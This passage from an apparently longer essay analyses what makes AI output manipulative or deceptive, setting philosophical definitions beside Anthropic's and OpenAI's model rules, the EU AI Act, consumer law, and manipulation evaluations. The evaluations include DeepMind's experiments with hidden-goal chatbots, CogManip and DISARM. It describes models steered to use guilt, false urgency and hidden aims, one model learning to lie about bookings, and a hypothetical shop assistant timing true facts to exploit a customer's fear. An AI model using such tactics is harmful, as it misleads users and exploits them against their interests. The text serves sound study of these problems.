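The other compromise is that people and machines can manipulate as a team. Even a system that runs by itself for long periods has people who designed it, monitor it and decide whether to keep using it. This describes the hotel site better than blaming only the tool or only the owner. But a team can share the aim of getting more bookings without any member intending to mislead guests, so the original problem remains unless the owner learns that the notice about rooms is usually false and leaves it up. She is then knowingly keeping guests misled, which is deception even without a special theory of machines.

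### Carelessness

Many owners will be somewhere between ignorance and knowledge, and their lack of care may matter more than their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Baron's argument that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what you want, "together with recklessness" about how you do it. The manipulator needn't be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks don't pay her enough attention. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

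Joan's example is of limited help in judging machines because it depends on our suspecting her of a motive that she hasn't admitted to herself. It shows at most that manipulation needn't be conscious. Baron's description fits the hotel's owner if she wanted bookings and didn't care how the tool got them, but it doesn't fit the tool, which can be neither reckless nor malicious.

Klenk's account, on which manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons, can extend to systems without clear intentions because Klenk allows us to read it in terms of function. If the function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching rather than to reveal reasons to them, it is manipulative whatever anyone intended. But the function of the notice about the beach is also to raise bookings. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative on this view, which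 would make the label useless.

It may help to compare, as Klenk suggests, what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and to treat a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. A tool designed to inform guests would probably also mention the beach, but it wouldn't claim that only one room was left. A developer could approximate this comparison for a chatbot by giving the same model different instructions.

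We can also look for carelessness in the system's designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible view that an algorithm is manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent this. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they agree that companies should take precautions before releasing one.

This account explains responsibility well, but it is odd as a definition. Suppose two hotel sites show the same false notice, one despite careful checks and the other because nobody checked. Only the careless site would have a manipulative tool, even though guests of both sites make the same mistake for the same reason. It seems better to blame only the careless owner but classify what happened to both groups of guests the same way. Noggle similarly distinguished judging a person's guilt from setting policy, and the EU's AI law covers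 a system's effects as well as its purpose.

### What people would endorse on reflection

If we classify influence by its effects on people, we need a standard for when it has gone wrong. Covertness and harm, the other two dimensions that Carroll and colleagues discuss, don't quite provide one. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and it may apply to a great many AI systems because few people understand how they work. To measure harm, we have to compare people with how they would have been without the system, which is hard to estimate because people change anyway.

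Tarsney proposes that a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she is better informed. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behavior further from what she would endorse under those conditions. The speaker's state of mind is irrelevant, and a true statement can be deceptive or manipulative.

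A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to the question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately doesn't assume that she understands the information, reasons well or reaches the right answer. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think, without first agreeing on what is rational or good.

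For example, suppose Priya thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement would help her sleep. If she read everything available and took a week to think, she would put it at 60%. A chatbot's reply that moves her to 50% isn't deceptive, because it brings her closer to 60%. A reply that moves her to 20% or 95% is deceptive, because it leaves her 40 or 35 points away, when she started 30 points away. If the reply also gets her to buy a year's supply, it is manipulative when her better-informed self would consider this a worse choice than what she would otherwise have done.

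The word "endorse" matters because the informed Priya is advising the actual one. She wouldn't need to consult a doctor herself because she has read everything, but she might still think the actual Priya should.

Tarsney intends this as a stricter standard than the one we apply to people. We let lawyers claim to be confident that the jury will acquit, and we let carmakers advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a better one. People have learned to discount such claims, and nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that they can do unlimited damage this way. Both of these safeguards may be missing with AI. The standard even counts an accidental falsehood as deceptive if it tends to lead people away from what they would endorse, whether or not the falsehood helped earn the system a reward.

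Tarsney uses "deceptive" for influence on beliefs and "manipulative" for influence on choices, so this division is different from the one between deception and exploitation of weakness. Flattery that convinces someone she was right in a quarrel may play on her vanity, but Tarsney counts it as deceptive if she would think otherwise on reflection. Bill's lie to Anne about the bike is deceptive, and it also manipulates her choice to buy it if she would rather have kept her money. Emotional blackmail remains a difficult case because, if Irving means his threat, Tonya might endorse giving in even with full information and plenty of time.

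The test has surprising results when the listener ends up believing something true. Tarsney rejects standards based on truth or evidence partly because they would let an AI system hide the side effects of vaccines to convince people, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. But suppose Priya would reach the same conclusion after reading about the side effects. Hiding them then moves her toward the belief she would endorse, so the test counts it as deceptive about whether vaccines have side effects but not about whether they are safe. Leo's invented study likewise deceives his brother about the existence of the study, but not about the danger of smoking. The verdict depends on which belief is assessed, so an assessor who checks only the conclusion will miss the deception.

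A true belief can also fail the test. Semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee good reasoning, so a committed conspiracy theorist might read everything available and still believe the theory. By Tarsney's definition, a chatbot that talked him out of it with accurate evidence would be deceiving him. Tarsney could accept this result to avoid letting developers decide what people ought to believe, but it is a strange use of the word "deceive".

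Measuring all this directly would mean recording what many people believe or choose before and after hearing from the system, and what they endorse after a long look at the evidence. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. The paper therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that add missing context to other systems' output. It also suggests requiring anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. For the hotel site, disclosing the prompt might show only that somebody asked for notices that raise bookings. A defensive system could tell guests how many rooms were left, if that information was public.

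### The two routes without intention

For the deceptive route, two conditions can replace intention: the output tends to give people a false belief or keep one in place, and this effect is part of why the system produces it. The notice about rooms meets both. A wrong check-in time on the same page would meet only the first, as long as the right time would have brought in just as many bookings.

For manipulation that exploits weakness, we can require that an output works through something that makes it hard for people to resist or to judge well, and that this is part of the reason the system produces it. But people still have to decide what counts as a weakness. A testing tool has no beliefs about parents, so someone else must judge whether their guilt about holidays is one. To gather evidence, researchers could use Tarsney's test, showing parents the prices and the alternatives, giving them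 time to think, and asking whether they would endorse the booking. If most wouldn't, the notice probably exploited a weakness. The test has a limit, though, because the notice may have led parents to book through guilt even if most would endorse the booking, and their answers wouldn't reveal that.

Both versions also exclude some failed attempts that Rudinow's definition covers. Without referring to intention, we can still call a notice manipulative when it fails with one guest if it tends to work on others. But if a system uses a tactic only once and it fails, there is no track record to judge it by.

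## How company rules and law draw the line

Companies and legislators have had to write rules against manipulation while philosophers still disagree about what it is. Most of these rules mention both deception and the exploitation of weakness, but they combine the two differently, and only some require that anyone suffer harm.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values and behavior the company wants from them. The constitution calls itself the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behavior might not always match it.

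One clause on honesty bars Claude from trying to create a false impression of itself or the world, whether through lies, technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. David's remark about seeing Susan at the synagogue would break it. So would telling dying patients that a drug doubled survival time without mentioning that this meant two months instead of one. The clause is about what Claude tries to do, so an honest mistake doesn't break it. It is less clear whether the clause covers a misleading habit that Claude picked up in training without aiming to mislead anyone.

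A separate clause bars manipulation. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and it may appeal to their emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribes, or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, even when its claim is true. Claude would break the clause if it got a smoker to quit by exploiting his dread of disappointing his mother, even though smoking is dangerous and Claude had told him nothing false.

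Anthropic therefore treats deception and manipulation as two wrongs, whereas for Rudinow deceiving someone is one way of manipulating them. Bill's lie about the bike is wrong on either view. But separating the two wrongs lets us call the grumpy man who says "No clue!" to get rid of a passerby a liar without also calling him a manipulator. It also avoids the main objection to the two-route account, because nobody has to explain what deception and the exploitation of weakness have in common if they are separate wrongs. An influence like Iago's can violate both clauses.

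The words "accurate and relevant" set the same requirement as the repaired version of Barnhill's definition, that an emotion fit both the facts and the decision. An undertaker, for example, may not use a widow's grief to sell her a better coffin. The mention of biases also covers the surgeon who quotes the survival rate for its effect, since being swayed by wording is a bias even though nearly everyone has it. Claude could easily avoid the problem by giving both the survival rate and the death rate.

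Irving's threat to end the friendship was the hardest case for that repair, because Tonya's fear of losing him was accurate and relevant. Anthropic partly covers such cases elsewhere in the document, where it says that businesses building products on Claude can restrict what Claude does but can't use it to manipulate users against their own interests. Its examples of such manipulation include threats and false urgency, so the list again includes a kind of pressure, as Rudinow's original list did.

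The document also says that Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. So Anthropic treats hidden influence as a warning sign of manipulation, not as its definition.

All of this deliberately leaves a good deal to judgment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, but they grant that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Relying on judgment therefore makes Claude harder to check from outside. Two assessors could agree on exactly what Claude wrote to a user and still disagree about whether an appeal to her emotions was relevant.

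### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), draws the line in a different place. Its section "Don't have an agenda" forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and lists several ways of steering, including "psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts, selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

This is closer to Rudinow's structure than Anthropic's two clauses are, because it describes one wrong that an assistant can commit by several means. But whether steering is wrong here depends on whose agenda it serves. In one example, the store Acme tells its assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors toward Acme's products, and OpenAI wants the assistant to comply. By contrast, developers can't override the rule against pursuing revenue for OpenAI. When a user who is short of money asks about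 a paid ChatGPT plan, the assistant should point out that the free one may be enough.

A customer who knows that she is talking to Acme's assistant can expect it to favor Acme, just as residents could expect Nadia to favor the bypass because she was open about who paid her to promote it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks what it believes. OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the instruction, in which case she would be like a resident who takes Nadia for an independent expert. OpenAI still generally allows such instructions, though its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception.

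A further section tells the assistant not to lie, and counts withholding information as lying if the information would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This definition is wider than Carson's exception, which applied only when the speaker owed the hearer the information. But the rule is a default, which users and developers can override.

OpenAI has firmer rules about one weakness, loneliness. In October 2025 it added a section on users' ties to other people, and developers can't switch that section off. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. For example, if a user says she feels a little lonely, the assistant shouldn't reply that "talking to you makes me so happy". A narrow rule about specific conduct like this is easier to enforce than a general ban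 on exploiting weakness.

The notes also describe a March 2026 change to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing closely resembles the companion apps' "one more thing". OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone, and didn't have to decide whether curiosity is a weakness before making it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the Spec with a version built around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side. It shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they would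 like to hear, which rules out one kind of flattery. However, Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The "red line" principles, which apply to every use of OpenAI's models, are unchanged. One of them rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This principle goes further than the section on agendas because it also applies to a developer's purposes, but it is too general to settle whether a particular sales pitch violates it.

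In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider both what a user seems to want now and how her view might change if she learned something relevant, noticed a consequence she had missed, or had time to think it over. This is nearly Tarsney's test of what people would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The model may raise these considerations, but it mustn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Without that limit, a model could justify a lot of manipulation by predicting that the user would later approve.

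Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in rules about influence, because nearly everyone already agrees about the easy cases.

### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, and two of its clauses concern manipulation. Clause (a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Clause (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

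A technique alone isn't enough to break clause (a). An authority has to establish a chain of further facts:

1. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. As a result, they take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
3. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Distorting people's behavior can be either the system's objective or just its effect. Clause (b) also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. An authority therefore has less to prove when the target is a child rather than an ordinary adult.

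Clause (a) covers deception and also most of what Rudinow would call playing on a weakness, so the two clauses don't separate deception from exploitation of weakness. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. That description includes playing on vanity, a tendency to feel guilty or the near-universal bias toward thinking one was in the right. Clause (b) gives a few groups extra protection. According to the guidelines, loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under clause (a). A companion app could therefore break clause (a) by exploiting a lonely adult and clause (b) by exploiting a lonely child with the same message.

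The guidelines' examples make the difference clearer. Under clause (a), they describe a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone, and a system that tailors persuasive messages to a person's vulnerabilities. The examples under clause (b) are an AI toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges, and a system that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor neighborhoods who are desperate for money.

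Open influence can also violate clause (a). The Act's preamble mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. That description fits the mother's guilt trip better than any account that requires manipulation to be hidden. The preamble also says that lawful, ordinary advertising isn't in itself a harmful manipulative practice.

The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, although the word seems to bring back the requirement of intention, which caused a problem in the case of the hotel site whose testing tool chose the notices. Under this reading, a system can count as manipulative if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings, even if nobody wanted it to. That would cover the model that learned from simulated users' ratings to lie about bookings, as long as the lies were likely to cause significant harm.

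The harm requirement is the biggest departure from the philosophical accounts. One of the guidelines' examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. Users may find quitting stressful, but the chatbot isn't likely to cause them significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. Most philosophers would say that the chatbot manipulates its users and then argue about whether this is justified. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, clause (a) requires harm in the outcome as well as in the process. An app that keeps users for an extra minute and a half with "one more thing" is almost certainly legal, although small harms can add up if the app does this to the same person every night. The fact that a tactic is legal therefore doesn't show that it isn't manipulative.

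The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules on penalties since August 2 of that year. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the clauses mean. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and wouldn't change the wording of either clause.

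### Misleading and aggressive selling

An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is closer to the two-route account. It divides unfair selling into misleading and aggressive practices, and it applies whether or not the seller uses AI.

A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer in some other way, "even if the information is factually correct". Leaving out information that consumers need can also be misleading. These rules closely match the idea of manipulation as deception, including deception through true statements. The hotel site's false claim that only one room was left is a straightforward case.

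Aggressive practices match the weakness route less closely. They work by harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. The directive therefore covers coercion and pressure, which Rudinow left out of his final definition, but not every way of exploiting a weakness. "Don't let your kids down this summer" on a hotel site plays on parents' guilt, but the site has no obvious power over the parents, and they can close the page.

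The directive also addresses weakness in other ways. Courts deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider its timing and persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The undertaker and the widow are a clear example. The directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them. Credulity is a character trait, like the gullibility of Rudinow's targets, and the AI Act's list includes nothing like it.

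The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if the consumer doesn't buy. The ban applies even if the claim is true, and nobody has to show that the consumer was unusually soft-hearted. Regulators can deal with emotional blackmail much more easily this way than by asking whether kindness is a weakness. But a blacklist, like the right Sunstein proposes, works best against familiar tactics.

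The law has had more trouble with biases that everyone shares. The directive's standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice held that such a person's decisions can still suffer from cognitive biases. But it also held that offering a customer a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time isn't automatically aggressive or unfair, even if the framing might make the customer think the two go together, so a court has to look at the circumstances. This is probably right, since a rule against benefiting from any bias would make most advertising illegal.

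Unlike the AI Act, the directive doesn't require significant harm. The practice only has to be likely to lead consumers to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A company can therefore break consumer law with a chatbot that the AI Act permits.

### Manipulation on a large scale

The directive and the bans in Article 5 cover particular practices and systems. The AI Act also has rules for the general-purpose models behind many of these systems. Developers can show that they comply with these rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined to.

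The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

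Persuasion is the surprising item on that list, because every philosophical account contrasts it with manipulation. Under the two-route account, Nadia wasn't manipulating the town, but a model that could do what she did in millions of conversations at once, for whoever paid, might count as a risk under the code. The experiments on political persuasion support including it, since the models in them relied mainly on information. Barnhill's point about harm to an election as a whole also supports including it.

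The code is much less useful for judging a single conversation. It covers what a model could do to a society, so a developer could comply fully even if its model occasionally makes a user feel guilty for leaving.

### True facts at a bad moment

Suppose Ruth, who lives alone in an EU country, asks an online shop's assistant about door locks one afternoon. Someone broke into a house on her street last week. The assistant describes a few locks. At one in the morning she writes again to say that she keeps hearing noises and can't sleep. The assistant now tells her that most burglars in her area get in through the back door, that a €400 alarm would cover hers, and that the shop can deliver it tomorrow.

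All of this is true and the assistant leaves out nothing important. It had the same facts in the afternoon, but it waited because it had learned from earlier sales that they persuade frightened customers more easily. Ruth buys the alarm, and a week later she thinks a €40 bolt would have been enough.

| Rule | Likely verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-route account | Manipulation | The timing works because fear makes it hard for her to judge |
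| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Probably a breach | True facts don't excuse exploiting a weakness |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Unclear | The agenda is the shop's, but the model should support her agency |
| AI Act, clause (a) | Probably allowed | Wasting €400 is hardly a significant harm |
| AI Act, clause (b) | Allowed | Being frightened isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities |
| Consumer law on misleading practices | Allowed | The facts are accurate and complete |
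| Consumer law on aggressive practices | Arguable | Timing counts, but the shop may have no power over her |
| Code of Practice | Not applicable | It concerns what models can do to large populations |

Anthropic's rules don't give a certain answer, because Ruth's fear is relevant. A burglary nearby is a good reason to think about an alarm, and an honest friend might mention the back door too. The objection is that the assistant waited to raise these facts, when she could have used them in the afternoon, while she was able to compare an alarm with a bolt. The constitution also asks Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing as well as their immediate interests. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who says his boss will fire him if he doesn't fix some code, where Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. A Claude model that behaved as they hope might tell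 Ruth about the alarm and add that she could decide in the morning.

Under OpenAI's rules, a lot depends on what the shop asked for. The Acme example shows that a shop may have its assistant promote its own products, but not that the assistant may choose the moment when a customer is least able to think. The new passage about giving people a chance to think more deliberately counts against choosing that moment. But if that passage is only a default, the shop might be able to override it, and the answer would then depend on whether one shop's sales technique is "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

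Ruth's best legal argument is that the shop knowingly exploited a circumstance that impaired her judgment. A break-in at her own house would make this argument much stronger than one down the street. She would still have to show harassment, coercion or undue influence, and it isn't obvious that a shop's assistant does any of these by answering a customer's own message.

Small changes to the story would change which rules apply. If Ruth were 85 and had dementia, clause (b) could apply, provided the harm was significant. If the assistant persuaded her to spend her savings on a security system, the harm would be significant, and clause (a) could apply even though she belonged to no listed group. Neither change matters much under the two-route account, on which the assistant was already manipulating her. If the assistant had falsely told her that burglars had tried two more houses that night,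 it would have deceived her as well, and the shop would clearly have broken the law on misleading practices.

The case would also be hard to prove. An inspector who read only the conversation from one in the morning would see a polite assistant giving accurate answers to a worried customer. She would have to compare it with the afternoon conversation, and with what the assistant tells calm customers who ask about the same locks, to discover that the assistant had waited.

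## Whether evaluators can tell the two routes apart

An inspector would have to compare several conversations to find out what the online shop's assistant did to Ruth. Most researchers who test chatbots for manipulation use a simpler method. They list tactics, then have people or another AI model look for them in the chatbot's replies.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. They treat deception as a special case. Their definition is close to Rudinow's, which also names two means, but it adds Noggle's idea that both means produce a "faulty mental state."

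*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, had proposed the two means earlier. It defined manipulative output as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting biases and shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition doesn't require intention, so the hotel site's false notice about rooms would meet it. The newer definition includes the word "deliberately", which again raises the question of whether a testing tool or a chatbot does anything deliberately.

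El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client good evidence for exercising more and also shames him about his body. A chatbot can easily do both in one reply, and an evaluator then has to decide how to label the reply as a whole.

In the experiments, people rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. The topics were public policies, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, and a choice between two food supplements. Participants lived in the UK, the US or India. About a third read flip cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative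 tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

An AI judge then searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of those without it. Akbulut and colleagues call this frequency the model's propensity and the model's effect on people its efficacy. Propensity and efficacy were not closely related. The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposing side to the side that the chatbot or the cards favored.

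| Topic | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

For policy and finance, the difference between the two kinds of steering could have been due to chance. The researchers also measured whether people became more certain of a view they already held, whether they took a step such as signing a petition, and whether they gave up or risked bonus money. Across all four outcomes and three topics, the two kinds of steering differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons.

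The experiments can't establish that manipulation adds little to ordinary persuasion, because the model hid its goal from everyone it talked to. In the policy and finance experiments, people tended to agree, wrongly, that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective, with average ratings between 3.47 and 3.70 out of 5. So even when the model followed the instruction not to deceive anyone, a deception that the researchers had set up may have made it more persuasive.

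Efficacy also includes the effect of honest argument, since someone who changed her mind because the model gave her a good reason counts the same as someone who changed it out of guilt. The instruction not to deceive was part of non-explicit steering, so the two conditions may have differed in honesty as well as in the number of cues. The study therefore doesn't isolate either route.

The results for individual cues are also hard to interpret. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them because people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests.

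### Sorting the eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues don't sort their cues by route. Their definitions suggest the following division, though some of the entries are debatable.

| Cue | Deceptive? | Plays on a weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Yes: the reward is very unlikely to come | Not necessarily |
| False urgency or scarcity | Yes, if the deadline or shortage is invented | Yes: hurry leaves people less able to think |
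| Appeals to guilt | Not necessarily | Yes, unless the guilt is deserved |
| Appeals to fear | Yes: the danger is exaggerated or invented | Often: frightened people judge badly |
| Pressure to conform | Only if the supposed norm doesn't exist | Yes: most people want to fit in |
| Doubt about the user's own perception | Yes, if the user had perceived things correctly | Yes: people who distrust themselves resist less |
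| Doubt about the user's surroundings | Only if the people or institutions are reliable | Not necessarily |
| Othering and maligning | Usually: it blames people unfairly | Often: it draws on prejudice |

An accurate warning about a real danger neither deceives nor exploits a weakness, and it doesn't meet the definition of an appeal to fear. A true statement that ten tickets are left is harder to classify, because the definition of false urgency covers any pressure that emphasizes limited time, even when the limit is real. An evaluator who followed the definition would count the statement as false urgency if it pressured the buyer, while one who went by the name would not.

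Only false promises belong clearly to a single route, so nobody can tell how much of the 30.3% was deceptive and how much exploited a weakness. The 8.8% is also puzzling, because appeals to fear were among the most common cues in both conditions, and by definition they exaggerate or invent a danger. Either the model deceived people after the researchers had told it not to, or the judge counted accurate warnings as appeals to fear.

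The judge's record makes the second explanation plausible. Its accuracy was 94.8% on examples that experts had marked as clearly containing or clearly lacking a cue. Akbulut and colleagues then collected harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge's accuracy against those labels fell to 57.3%.

Akbulut and colleagues also had experts label a few of the hard examples. The experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge interprets the cues more consistently than laypeople do. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low, and it seems safer to conclude that nobody could identify these cues reliably in difficult cases. The judge probably does better on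 ordinary conversations, which include many easy cases.

Google published some of the efficacy results in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a document that describes the model and its safety tests, before the propensity results appeared in the paper. From efficacy results alone, a reader of the card can learn that the model changes people's minds, but not whether it does so by evidence, deception or pressure. Other developers also mention manipulation or related ideas in such documents, but they have no settled standard for testing it.

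### Separating the tactic from the vulnerability

To tell the routes apart, an evaluator needs to record what the influencer did separately from any weakness in the target that it relied on. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early dataset, does this by labeling 4,000 movie dialogues for both the manipulator's techniques and the victim's vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are easier to label in movies than in real conversations, because screenwriters usually show the audience where a character is weak, while a person asking a chatbot for advice may not reveal any weakness.

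*DarkBench* (2025) takes its categories from dark patterns in websites and apps. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it tests single replies for patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. A chatbot can retain users by lying, by playing on their loneliness, or by being interesting, so a high score would not show which method it used. The test's developers also caution that their own perspectives may have influenced which patterns they chose and how they defined them.

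*The Hidden Puppet Master* distinguishes more carefully between how hidden an influence is, which vulnerability it exploits, and how closely the influencer tailors it to one person. The researchers had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and could choose among 17 tactics, including guilt, flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Some aims were good for the user and others were harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot. Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that someone would move toward the harmful belief.

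Plain lying isn't one of the 17 tactics. The closest thing to deception in this scheme is the hidden aim. This fits the two-route account quite well, because an evaluator can record that a chatbot misled someone about its purpose without first deciding which tactic it used.

The same researchers ran several existing manipulation detectors on all the conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly with belief change (0.137), and the other scores had almost no correlation. Even a perfect detector might not predict belief change, because manipulation can fail and honest advice can change someone's mind, so these low correlations don't make the detectors useless.

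Rudinow's division is easiest to recognize in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 15 strategies into three groups. The first distorts information, for example by fabricating facts or faking authority. The second works on emotions, for example through emotional blackmail or by encouraging dependency. The third uses strategic moves such as bluffing and pretending to be neutral, which mostly deceive people about the chatbot itself.

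Thirteen models each went through 1,000 scenarios, and GPT-4o played the user and judged the results. It gave each conversation up to 10 points for each of 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was in the same range as those four on a popular ranking of general ability.

Exploitation is easy to find in these conversations because Yue and colleagues wrote it into the setup. They gave each simulated user a personality with particular weaknesses, told the chatbot what the weaknesses were, and gave it a hidden objective. They also told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot hit a weakness. Evaluators don't have this information about real people.

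The scoring also makes manipulation easy to find. Yue and colleagues told the judge that one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation, and that it shouldn't give a zero lightly. They also let the judge read the model's private reasoning, which is good evidence of what the model was trying to do. But the same judge scored how well the user resisted, so the strong correlation between more manipulation and less resistance (−0.89) may partly reflect consistency in the judge's own scoring. The same doubt applies to their finding that fabrication and faked authority were rare but coincided with some of the steepest drops in resistance.

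### What happens when people see the tactic

If deception and exploiting weakness work differently, telling people the truth and checking whether they are still influenced might distinguish the two. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this test. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half also saw a warning and then labels on the chatbot's replies, which named the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could open a reply to see which of the 17 tactics it used and which hidden aim the tactic might serve.

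People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. This suggests that much of the influence depended on people not knowing what was going on. The daughter in Cohen's example, by contrast, knows what her mother is doing and gives in anyway.

The experiment doesn't show, though, that the chatbot worked mainly by deception. The labels corrected people's belief that it had no agenda, but they also pointed out the pressure, and people may find guilt or flattery easier to resist once someone has named it. To separate these effects, the experiment would need one version that revealed only the hidden aim and another that named only the tactic. Even then, the result would apply only to beliefs, whereas a guilt trip often changes what people do without changing what they believe.

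Smith and colleagues couldn't reliably label the replies from their text. When two of them labeled 100 replies independently, their agreement was 0.352 to 0.486 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. An AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.010 to 0.106. They dropped the classifier and had the chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply, so that the labels could come from the plan. A company could do the same with a chatbot it controlled that reported its plans honestly, but a regulator with only the transcript could not.

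### Where raters agree

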